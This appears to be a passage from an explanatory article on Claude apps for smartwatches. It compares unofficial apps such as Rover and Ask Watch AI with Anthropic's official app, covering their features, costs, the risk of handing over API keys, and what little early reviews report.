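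Rover, another assistant for watches, was available by June 2026. According to the App Store's *Rover!* listing, users enter their key on the iPhone, and the watch can then reach Claude over Wi-Fi or cellular without the phone. They can choose Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and can start by telling Siri "Ask Rover a question", which Anthropic's own app doesn't seem to offer.

The App Store's *Ask Watch AI* listing describes a more ambitious app that works with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and ten other AI services. It offers three ways to ask a question on the watch:

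- **Voice Chat:** a continuous hands-free conversation, much like Claude's voice mode.
- **Dictate AI:** the user speaks or types and then reads the answer.
- **Speak AI:** push-to-talk, which Claude offers on phones but apparently not on the watch.

Ask Watch AI can also send the same question to several AI services and show the answers side by side. It had a Claude option by March 2026.

Both apps are free to download. Ask Watch AI sells a one-time upgrade for $9.99 and, since the spring, subscriptions for people who don't want to use their own keys. Users of either app who use their own keys also pay for each request, so someone who only wants to talk to Claude will usually find Anthropic's app cheaper and easier to set up.

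The official app also has the advantage of working with the user's existing Claude account. Rover keeps its own history on the user's devices, and its listing doesn't mention connected tools such as Gmail. Someone who planned a trip with Claude on their laptop would probably have to explain the plans again in Rover.

Users of unofficial apps also have to trust the developer with their key, because anyone who obtained it could run up charges. Rover's developer says messages go directly to Anthropic and that it collects no data. The App Store attributes these statements to the developer, so they aren't the result of an independent check.

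Even using Claude with outside tools on a watch wasn't new. An unofficial app for Pebble smartwatches was available by March 2026. *Claude by Ilia Breitburg*, a forum post about the app, lists voice input, web search and "Remote MCPs" among the app's features. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside services. This app also requires the user's own key.

People could already approve an AI agent's actions from the wrist before Anthropic's app. Moshi's *Apple Watch*, a guide available by May 2026, describes a watch app with an inbox that puts pending approvals at the top. The user taps one, reads the agent's request and answers it there. Moshi groups requests by session, project and host computer, so it seems to be mainly for programmers. Anthropic's app lets people who use Claude for everyday tasks approve actions this way without setting up a separate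 service.

More apps of this kind may follow, because Anthropic has given other developers a way to add Claude to their own watchOS 27 apps.

### Early reviews

Early coverage contains little hands-on testing. The closest to a review is a Gizchina article by Nick Papanikolopoulos, published less than 13 hours after the update reached the App Store. It offers first impressions and can't show how well the app works over several weeks.

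Most of the other launch articles mainly repeat Anthropic's announcement. Erard lists the features and requirements, and Keverenge also describes Anthropic's demonstration video. Neither reports how quickly Claude answered, how often it misheard someone or how much battery a conversation used. iMagazine published on launch day, when its writers still didn't know whether the app would work without the iPhone nearby.

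iMagazine does judge Claude to be much more flexible than Siri, but this isn't a test of the two on the same requests. It also reflects conditions in Poland, where the magazine says there is no decent version of Siri. Voice mode doesn't seem to support Polish either, so Polish users would probably have to speak another language to Claude as well.

The early reports are more useful for small details. Schock and iMagazine both write that Claude starts listening as soon as the app opens. Anthropic's instructions don't mention this, but since two outlets describe it, it probably happens in at least some cases. New users may want to check the screen when they open the app, in case Claude is already listening to a private conversation nearby.

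User reviews of the unofficial apps don't provide the missing information. Rover had too few ratings for the App Store to show a summary. Ask Watch AI's listing includes praise from someone who had used its prompts to create a personal watch assistant, but the reviewer doesn't say which AI service they used.

Battery use is the easiest of these for users to check themselves. They can note the charge before and after a ten-minute conversation, once on Wi-Fi and once on cellular if their watch has it, since the connection may affect the result.
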